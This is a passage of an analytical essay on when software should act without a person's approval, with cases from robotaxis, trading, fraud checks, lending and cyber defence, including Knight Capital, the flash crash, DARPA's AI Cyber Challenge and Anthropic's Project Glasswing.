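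The queue may not be the whole explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and points to the danger of cars losing contact with remote staff. Waymo's account doesn't mention lost connections, and the company directed its fleet to pull over, so it could still reach at least some of its cars. Extra reviewers would not help a car that had no connection.

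Answering each car separately may not clear the road either. Some of the stalled taxis were blocking one another, so staff might have to move particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies autonomous vehicles, wants regulators to demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could cut power and phone links and block roads at the same time, just when ambulances most need clear streets.

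## Finance: trading speed, fraud checks and lending decisions

A person would be too slow to handle even one order on a stock exchange, where rival computers compete to trade within millionths of a second. This differs from the delay in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars waited because too many of them needed a person at once. A bank has a fraction of a second to approve a card payment, but can often take hours to decide on a loan.

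### How a fast trader profits from a stale quote

A market maker is a firm that continually offers to buy and sell a share and earns the spread, the difference between its two prices. Suppose it offers to buy at £9.99 and sell at £10.01. Then prices jump in a related market, and every firm's computer calculates that the share is now worth £10.05.

1. The market maker's offer to sell at £10.01 is now stale, or out of date, so its computer sends a message to cancel it.
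2. At almost the same moment, other firms' computers send orders to buy at £10.01.
3. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.
4. If a buy order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer gets a share worth £10.05 for £10.01, and the market maker loses 4p.

Everyone saw the same news, so the winner needed only a faster connection. Market makers cover their losses in these races by widening their spreads, which makes trading more expensive for ordinary investors. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm has to pay for speed to keep up.

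Ordinary market data show only the orders that succeed, which makes these races hard to see. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used London Stock Exchange records from nine weeks in autumn 2015 that also included failed attempts to trade or cancel. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races made up about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

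An average race was worth about £2, but across all trading the races cost investors about half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they lose to the spread, by 17%. Extrapolating from one exchange, they estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

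Newer evidence suggests the races have continued. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counted an average of 68 opportunities of this kind per share per day across 120 American shares between 2010 and 2023. It inferred them from price changes, so the figure isn't comparable with London's. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined orders that reach Chicago's futures exchange within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation for the close timing, but the exchange's public data don't include the losing orders.

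A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react to a signal, at least 20,000 times as long as the usual margin by which one firm beats another to a trade. No firm could have a person approve each of these trades and still win. But the winning firm benefits largely at the market maker's expense, and investors gain almost nothing when a price adjusts a few microseconds sooner.

Investors gained when computers replaced people on trading floors. Aquilina and colleagues note that this change made trading cheaper overall, and that most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms were still measuring their speed in milliseconds several years later, so investors had most of the benefit of automation before firms competed over microseconds.

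### Auctions that remove the reward for speed

Exchanges' rules set the deadline in these races, so exchanges could change it. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges stop processing orders one at a time. They would instead collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction in which everyone trades at one price.

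Suppose the news about the £10.05 share arrives halfway through an interval. The fastest buyer's order reaches the exchange 5 microseconds before the market maker's cancellation, so under today's rules the buyer trades at the old price. In the auction, both messages arrive long before the interval ends, so the exchange removes the stale offer before anyone can trade on it.

If the market maker fails to cancel, the fast traders have to compete on price. Suppose 1,000 shares are on offer at £10.01, and three traders each bid for all of them, at £10.03, £10.04 and £10.05. The highest bidder gets the shares, and the auction price is at least £10.04, because at any lower price at least two traders would want them all. The market maker loses at most 1p a share instead of 4p.

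A lead of 5 microseconds could still matter if the news came so close to the end of an interval that the buyer's order arrived in time for the auction but the cancellation did not. With intervals of 100,000 microseconds, that would happen about once in 20,000 times. Traders would therefore have little reason to pay for such a small lead, and investors would wait at most a tenth of a second.

One objection to batch auctions is that market makers might offer to trade less. They often protect themselves by trading a related share or future at the same moment, which is harder if one market makes them wait for an auction while another trades continuously. But Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in a letter to the US futures regulator that batching would increase the amount on offer and make small flash crashes less likely. The 17% saving supports their case, but Aquilina and colleagues calculated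 it from continuous trading, not from a market that uses batch auctions.

Adoption is probably the greater obstacle. An exchange that switched alone could lose customers who want to trade immediately, even if investors would be better off once every exchange had switched. Exchanges also have a financial reason to keep the race going. They earn money from selling data and speed rather than from trading fees, according to a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Budish.

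Several exchanges have proposed a smaller change called a speed bump, which typically delays some incoming orders very briefly to give market makers time to withdraw stale quotes. Aquilina and colleagues list proposals from five exchanges between 2015 and 2019, including the Chicago Stock Exchange and the London Metal Exchange, and note that regulators have reached no broad consensus on how to respond. A speed bump keeps trading continuous, so it is easier to introduce than an auction. But if it delays only the orders that would take up a quote, an advertised price may disappear before an ordinary investor's order arrives.

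### The flash crash

Faster trading also spreads mistakes faster. On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. According to the official report, quoted by TraderPlanet, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices far from their values moments earlier.

The regulators traced the crash to one large sale. A trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the trader used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

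The rule was based on the assumption that a busy market could absorb more sales. But high-frequency firms had begun to pass the same contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep them, so the algorithm sold faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the low point. In that time, all the investors reducing their holdings sold a net 80,000 contracts, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000.

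At 2:45:28 pm, the exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The pause was too short for people to confer, but long enough to interrupt the feedback between the algorithms. But it covered only the futures, and a second shortage of buyers was developing in individual shares at about the same time.

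The algorithm sold for about 20 minutes, so the trader could have watched the price and stopped the sale. A price limit set before the sale began could also have stopped it, without anyone having to watch. The sale didn't require giving the algorithm unlimited discretion in a falling market.

### Circuit breakers

None of the existing market-wide circuit breakers, which stop trading after a large fall, activated that day, according to Benzinga's *SEC Report*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore worked with the exchanges on new ones. They began with pauses for single shares, then in April 2011 proposed replacing these with "limit up-limit down", according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). The mechanism sets a band around a share's average price over a recent period, often five minutes. Pollackov explains that trading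 halts when the price reaches the edge of the band.

Market-wide breakers last longer, stopping trading in all American shares and options for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by a set percentage, according to IFLR's *PRIMER*. They activated four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic; before that, they had last activated in 1997 (Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*). The SEC made them permanent in 2022.

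Software makes the urgent decision to halt trading for 15 minutes, under conditions people chose earlier. The halt gives people time to read the news, check their systems and decide whether they still want to trade. The four halts in 2020 don't show how much this helps, because nobody can observe how prices would have moved without them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million because of an error in the software that sent its orders to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

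Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function divided a customer's order into smaller ones and relied on a counter to stop when it had bought or sold enough. Knight had since moved the counter and never retested the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on the old function, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old function ran and sent orders to the market without stopping.

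While processing 212 small customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

Knight's staff had plenty of chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, and it didn't display the account's limit, so they had to know it already. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers fail in the same way.

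The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block could have stopped the trading almost at once, whereas staff had not found the cause after half an hour. A person could still have disconnected the system within the 45 minutes, but Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should do so.

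In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure. The rule required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset financial limits. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

Citigroup's London business later had the opposite problem, with software that did require a person's approval. In May 2022, a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* says the order produced 711 alerts in one pop-up window, where only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Most were warnings that the trader could, and did, override without reading them all.

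Citigroup's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the other $189 billion went to a selling algorithm. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, and the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, fined it £27.8 million. Citigroup had no absolute limit on an order's total value. Such a limit could have stopped the whole sale, and a trader with a real reason to exceed it could have asked a colleague to raise it.

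### Card payments and the cost of a wrong refusal

When a customer taps a card in a shop, the bank has to accept or refuse the payment while the customer waits at the till, which is too little time for an analyst to review it. Software instead estimates the risk of fraud from information such as the amount, the place and the customer's recent spending, and refuses the payment if the risk is too high.

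Alerting an analyst would still provide part of the benefit of automatic refusal, because thieves often use a stolen card more than once. Suppose a thief makes six payments at five-minute intervals and the software flags all of them. If an analyst blocks the card 12 minutes after the first alert, the first three payments go through and the last three fail. Automatic refusal stops all six, so the alert provides half the benefit. An analyst who responded in two minutes would stop five payments, or 83%. More staff can therefore recover most of the benefit when a thief reuses a card, but they can't stop the first payment.

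Automatic refusal also affects honest customers. In a hypothetical set of one million payments, 1,000 are fraudulent, and the software refuses 800 of those and 4,000 honest ones. Five out of six refusals are therefore mistakes, even though 99.6% of honest payments go through. Analysts would need 240 hours to check all 4,800 refusals at three minutes each, and most customers would have left the shop before their payment was reviewed.

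The customer can do the check instead. The bank texts the customer to ask whether the payment is genuine, and the customer confirms it and taps again. The customer knows the answer, unlike the software or an analyst, and a wrong refusal delays the payment by perhaps half a minute. Some wrong refusals do more harm, for example to a traveller who needs petrol at night and has no phone signal. But a wrong refusal is usually easier to reverse than a wrong approval, because the money hasn't moved. So software can reasonably refuse a payment on weaker evidence than it would need for a less reversible action, such as closing the account.

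A large bank transfer is different because the bank can usually hold it for an hour while somebody phones the customer. The software therefore needs the authority to delay the transfer, but not to decide whether it goes through.

AI agents that shop or pay bills for their users often have time to ask for approval as well. A user can confirm a hotel booking with one tap, and the price will seldom change in the meantime. Approval becomes impractical if an agent makes hundreds of small payments an hour, and a user asked to confirm them all might soon click through them as Citigroup's trader did. A cap on total spending and a list of permitted sellers would limit the damage without interrupting the user, though they wouldn't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing within the cap. An agent that trades shares would also need a limit on its total position, like the one Knight failed to enforce,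 because many small orders can add up to a large loss.

### Lending: machine against person

A lender has time for a person to read an application, so speed is a weaker reason for removing the loan officer. The main question is whether the officer makes better or worse decisions than the software.

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) studied 140,000 loan applications to an American company that finances car purchases. The company randomly assigned each one to a human underwriter, who decides whether to lend and on what terms, or to an algorithm that did the same job alone. According to the published version, the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and were 6.8% less likely to default. The default figure is relative, so if 24 of every 100 loans made by people defaulted, about 22 of the algorithm's would.

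Human underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. The gap was also larger where the underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the company's. Lenders in this market bid against each other for each loan, so an underwriter can win more business by charging too little.

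Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the algorithm beat the company's existing staff. But it wasn't a matched comparison, because no underwriters made the final decision after seeing the algorithm's recommendation. Paying underwriters for profitable loans instead of for winning bids might also have produced part of the gain.

### Lending: more discretion or less

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 companies that supply goods to other businesses on credit. The companies used an AI that scored each customer's risk and recommended how much credit to allow. The researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider for adjusting the recommendation, and invited them to use their expertise and private information.

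Suppliers with the slider departed further from the AI's recommendations, and their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more. This improvement was limited to private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The extra discretion made no clear difference for other private firms or for public companies. When several suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on more risk but also gained more sales.

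The two experiments made different comparisons, which is why they seem to disagree about whether people help. Jansen and colleagues compared the AI alone with the person alone. Costello and colleagues compared two groups of people who all had the AI, and encouraged one group to depart from it more. They say they were not testing the AI against people. An AI can outperform unaided underwriters, as in the car-loan study, and still benefit from the knowledge of a supplier who has learned that a small customer just lost its largest contract.

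The suppliers and underwriters also differed in their knowledge and incentives. The suppliers dealt with the same businesses repeatedly and bore the loss if one didn't pay. The underwriters judged car buyers mostly from application forms and had a reason to approve loans on generous terms. It is still uncertain whether private knowledge explains the suppliers' gains. *Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, points out that suppliers made more of their adjustments for newer customers, whom they presumably knew less well. The slider may have helped partly by making suppliers more attentive.

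A Chinese lender provides evidence closer to the missing comparison. From 2021 to mid-2023, its AI decided all small-business loan applications without human involvement. After a cap on interest rates led the AI to reject too many applicants, the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions using the AI's recommendation and a short interview. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the profit on loans approved in 2024 with the estimated profit under the AI's terms.

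On average the officers reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, but they increased it in 52% of cases. They did better when they used information that is hard to put on a form, such as whether a borrower's family would help or why somebody was suing the business. They did worse when they knew the borrower personally, when they had fallen behind colleagues in loans approved, and in the half-hour before dinner. After the company began judging officers more explicitly on defaults, personal ties harmed their decisions less, but tiredness harmed them more.

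The average therefore combines large gains and large losses, and the lender might do best by sending officers only the applications where they can improve the decision. However, the estimate includes only loans that the officers approved, so it leaves out any good borrowers they turned away and any bad loans they prevented. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans.

*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when their instructions encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations.

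### When the economy changes suddenly

A model trained on past borrowers may fail when the economy changes. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared automated and human decisions on American car loans before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Lenders did not choose at random which applications to automate, so Khoei compared borrowers just above and just below the credit scores above which many lenders relied more on automation.

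Before the pandemic, the two kinds of loan performed about equally well. Afterwards, the automated loans defaulted more often. Human underwriters had responded to the danger by approving smaller, shorter loans, while the automated systems had not. The comparison covers borrowers with fairly good credit scores, for whom Jansen and colleagues also found little difference in normal times.

The pandemic resembles Meehl's broken leg, since people knew a decisive fact that the formula did not include. A credit manager could have used that fact without reading every application, by making a single decision to lower the maximum loan for all automated approvals, much as Waymo sent its cars information about power cuts. Case-by-case review would still have helped to distinguish, say, a nurse from a cruise-ship worker with the same credit score. Lenders sent only modestly more applications to people,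 because they had too few underwriters and could not quickly hire others. A company that removes its staff in normal times may not be able to get them back when it needs them.

### Investment advice that customers follow

Good advice is useful only if the customer acts on it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this with a large German savings bank in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*. An AI estimated the default risk of personal loans and recommended which to invest in. Then 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's estimates and made their own final recommendations.

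The bankers' recommendations matched the AI's in about 70% of cases and were about three percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bankers took roughly ten minutes to assess their ten loans, so keeping them in charge added about a minute per loan.

In the second stage, bank customers received €100 to invest in each of ten loans and could change their minds after seeing advice. Some received the AI's advice, while others received advice from a banker who had used the AI. Both sets of advice were right about seven of the ten loans. Customers followed the advice more often when it came from a banker, particularly for risky loans, and ended up better off.

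The customers did not seem to think that a banker and an AI together made better predictions. Those told only about the banker followed the advice just as often, and a later online experiment suggested that people found advice emotionally easier to trust when a person was involved. That trust would be harmful if the advice were bad. The analysis covered only 130 customers and ten loans, so the experiment is limited evidence of how people manage their savings.

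Even so, removing the banker would have saved a minute per loan, made no clear difference to accuracy and left customers less willing to take good advice. An automated service may still help people who can't afford an adviser. It could offer them the same recommendations at any hour, and they would have time to decide for themselves whether to invest.

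## Cyber defence: containment, patching and counterattack

A company with an intruder in its network may have only minutes before the intruder reaches other computers. Security companies often argue that attacks at machine speed require defence at machine speed, but whether they do depends on the task. Defenders may need to cut off a compromised computer within seconds, while repairing flawed software takes hours to weeks and striking back at the attacker has no natural deadline.

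### How fast intruders spread

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's entry into one computer and their first move to another. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminals' breakout time averaged 29 minutes in 2025 and that the fastest was 27 seconds. It calls the average 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of entry, according to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

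Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has published an even shorter time for criminals who specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to another group. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from entry to hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations followed this pattern. The second group also has to use the access before it can do any damage.

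Both companies sell help against intruders, and their figures come from the intrusions they see, so other organisations may have more time or less.

Targets for analysts' response times are easier to find than measurements. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) describes a long-standing industry goal of detecting an intrusion in one minute, investigating it in ten and remedying it in 60. It calls the goal obsolete, but that goes too far, because an analyst can isolate a computer as soon as the investigation ends and clean it up later. The table shows what happens if the analyst isolates the computer 11 minutes after entry.

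| Event | Time after entry | Analyst who isolates the computer at 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest breakout | 27 seconds | More than 10 minutes late |
| Start of data theft in one intrusion | 4 minutes | 7 minutes late |
| Average breakout | 29 minutes | 18 minutes early |

A well-staffed team could therefore stop an average intruder but not the fastest ones. Many organisations probably miss the 11-minute target, especially at night, and an average of 29 minutes doesn't show how many intruders move sooner.

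Intruders are often inside a network for days before anyone notices. According to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), the median time they spent inside in Mandiant's cases rose from 11 days to 14. A system authorised to act within a second can't respond to an intruder until it detects one. Better detection would help whether software or a person then responded.

### Detecting an intrusion and blocking it

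Network defence has long offered a nearly matched comparison of responses with and without a human decision. An intrusion detection system inspects traffic and alerts an analyst when something looks malicious. An intrusion prevention system does the same inspection but blocks the suspicious traffic automatically. Some products, such as the open-source program Suricata, can do either with the same rules, so switching modes mainly changes whether the analyst or the software acts.

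Suppose a network carries 10 million connections a day, of which 100 are malicious. The rules flag 90 of those and one in every 10,000 legitimate connections, or about 1,000. In detection mode, analysts receive about 1,090 alerts a day. At five minutes each, that is about 91 hours of work, so a small team would fall behind. In blocking mode, the system stops the 90 attacks immediately but also blocks about 1,000 legitimate connections.

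Let *p* be the share of alerts that are real, *H* the extra harm that a real attack does while the system waits for an analyst, and *C* the cost of blocking an honest connection. Automatic blocking is better when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

In this example, *p* is about 8%, so blocking immediately is justified only if waiting would do at least 11 times as much harm as a wrong block. If an attack takes hours to do damage and an analyst answers within minutes, *H* is close to zero and blocking before the analyst answers gains almost nothing. If the attack can reach every computer in the building within a minute, *H* may be the cost of rebuilding them all, which far outweighs a few interrupted downloads. Immediate blocking is harder to justify if the legitimate connection carries test results to a hospital ward, because a wrong block would do more harm.

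Organisations can let the system block traffic under the rules that are seldom wrong and send the other alerts to analysts. This is sensible, but it makes any comparison between automatic blocking and analyst review unfair, because the system handles the easier cases. Its false alarm rate would rise if it acted on every alert.

### Isolating a computer or locking an account

Automatic containment usually has a low *C*. If software wrongly isolates a laptop, one employee may lose an hour of work, and an analyst can easily reconnect it. Even ten such mistakes for every real intrusion would waste only about ten hours of work, while a single intruder who spreads through the network can close a company for days. The action is also simple enough to specify beforehand, so the software doesn't have to be trusted with a complicated choice.

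A night shift could provide part of the same benefit. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes between four and five full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and illness. A large bank can afford that, so automation would help it mainly against the fastest intruders. Automation would also help a small firm with no night staff against slower intruders, which the firm would otherwise not respond to until morning.

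The case for automatic isolation is weaker for a server that runs a factory or holds a hospital's patient records, since disconnecting it could do as much harm as the intruder. An organisation can let the software isolate laptops without approval but require approval for named servers. It can also cap how many computers the software may isolate in an hour, so that one faulty rule can't shut down the whole office. The cap would slow containment during a real mass attack, so somebody must be available to lift it.

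Once the software has isolated the computer, the analyst has time to find out what happened, look for the intruder elsewhere and decide what to restore. The benefit depends on the software acting without approval for the first few minutes, but a person can make every decision after that.

### DARPA's test of automatic repair

Containment limits the damage from an intrusion, while patching removes the flaw that made it possible. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether software could find and patch flaws without human help. Entrants had to build fully autonomous systems that did this on real programs, according to *SoK* (2026), a later analysis of the contest.

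For the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source software. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. Some accounts still give 77% and 61%, because the organisers first counted 70 planted flaws.

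According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a "task" could be a patch, a proof that a flaw existed or an assessment of a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each distinct flaw they patched. That average includes the cost of searching for flaws, and several teams often worked on the same one, so a single system might patch a flaw for much less.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. According to CyberScoop, they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. Success on planted flaws therefore may not reliably predict how often such systems can repair real ones.

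The contest didn't test the effect of having a person approve each patch. If an expert had spent two hours checking each one, the average time per patch would have risen from 45 minutes to just under three hours. The job often takes weeks, so most of the speed came from having the AI write the patch. After the final, DARPA offered the teams further prizes for work on important software and tracked how the teams engaged with the people who maintain its code. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 flaws by March 2026.

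### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in important software. Within about six weeks, Anthropic and some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company concluded that progress was now limited by checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than by finding them.

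It is uncertain how much of the increase came from a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a clear advance in turning a known flaw into a working attack, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It found weaker evidence of an advance in finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may just have searched more. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

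Epoch AI thinks the practical gain may come from fewer false alarms, because experts then spend less time on each real flaw. That would speed up the work even if a person still checked everything.

By November, the flaws were piling up. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source software it scans:

| As of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
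| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check. The confirmed flaws include duplicates and some that maintainers don't plan to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), so fewer need a patch than were confirmed.

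VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, calculates that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in eight weeks. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix. Even by the larger figure, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

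### Which steps a person slows

The most visible delay caused by people is in checking the flaws that models find. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because nobody has had time to report them. Early users of Mythos and a rival OpenAI model found that people still had to direct the models and validate the results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

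Anthropic reported 3,225 flaws directly, without having its own reviewers check them first, sometimes because maintainers asked for unchecked findings. This gets reports out sooner, but the maintainers must then check them. VulnCheck reports that curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen could not see the post behind those figures. If the figures are right, skipping review at Anthropic created work for curl's volunteers.

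Microsoft and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, put more effort into checking findings before reporting them. Their pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Cornelißen's much smaller project sends maintainers only findings that it has checked and can demonstrate. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 it has reported.

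Writing and accepting a fix also takes people's time. Maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Unpaid volunteers do most of this work for JavaScript software, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026). The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many of those projects, paused its security work for almost three weeks in September and October so that people could rest, and no emergency arose during that time.

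Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Customers used Anthropic's Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by late May. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to code ownership, since a company can fix its own code without reporting the flaw to an outside volunteer and waiting. The tool proposes fixes, so customers could patch this quickly and still decide whether to apply each one. According to TNW (2026), a person must approve every patch in a scan that Anthropic announced in August. Anthropic also put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, which will pay for patching and for automating more of the work.

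A finished fix may still not reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from versions it has released. Once a patch is released, each organisation still has to install it. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Just Gave Defenders a Firehose. They’re Already Drowning* (2026) argues that installation has always been the main obstacle in large companies, because it means changing systems in daily use and getting several departments to agree.

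| Step | What takes the time | What removing a person's approval would save |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Computing | Almost nothing, since AI already searches alone |
| Checking | Experts reproducing each flaw | Much of the wait, if the AI can demonstrate the flaw reliably |
| Fixing | Designing the change and making sure it suits the program | Some of the wait, but maintainers must live with the code |
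| Testing | Running the new version under realistic conditions | Little, because the tests take the same time |
| Installing | Restarts, schedules and agreement between departments | Days or weeks, unless people have agreed in advance |

Phones and web browsers already avoid most of the delay in the last row. The owner agrees once to automatic updates, and the device installs each one overnight. A company could do the same for office laptops and still approve each update separately for critical machines.

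### The cost of haste

CrowdStrike, which publishes the breakout times, also provided the best-known example of an update that went out too fast. On 19 July 2024, it sent its security software a faulty file that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had affected 8.5 million machines. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

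CrowdStrike distributed the file quickly because it was meant to help the software recognise new threats. A bug in an automatic check let the file through, and CrowdStrike had not tried it on a small group of customers' computers first. If the company had sent it to 1% of those 8.5 million machines and waited to check that they still worked before updating the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed. Software could have halted the release when those computers stopped responding. A person approving the file might have missed the error, so a staged release would probably have been the better safeguard.

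More recent failures show that installing patches can be risky too. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a run of outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. Organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had helped to find, including some in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, failed to restart after the PHP patching.

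The other outages don't support the same conclusion. The government and several of the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not responsible. Even a careful review could miss a defect that stays hidden for months.

Organisations therefore have to weigh the risk of being attacked before they install a patch against the risk that the patch causes an outage. Suppose a company could test a patch for one more day. If there is a 0.1% chance that someone attacks through the flaw that day, and an attack would cost £10 million, the delay has an expected cost of £10,000. If the extra test has a 2% chance of preventing an outage that would cost £1 million, it is worth £20,000, and the company should wait. If attackers start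 using the flaw widely and the daily risk rises to 1%, the expected cost of waiting rises to £100,000, and the company should install the patch at once.

So far, few of the newly found flaws seem to need urgent patching. VulnCheck found evidence of attackers using only two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic. More may be exploited, since many of the flaws are recent. Epoch AI also expects that wide access to models like Mythos would force everyone to patch faster.

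When attackers do use a flaw, a fast patch may still come too late. Positive Technologies reports Mandiant's estimate that exploitation begins on average seven days before a patch is available. CrowdStrike counted 42% more flaws that attackers used before anyone had disclosed them. Defenders can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet, but they can gain time in other ways, for example by restricting access to the vulnerable system or requiring a second proof of identity at login. Anthropic recommends such measures because they don't depend on any one patch arriving in time.

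### Counterattack

A counterattack disables or breaks into the computers that an attack seems to come from. Acting quickly adds little because the defender can already cut the connection from inside their own network. A very fast counterattack might destroy stolen data before the thieves copied it elsewhere, but the defender couldn't know whether another copy existed. If the purpose is to punish the attacker or deter future attacks, responding a month later may work as well as responding immediately.

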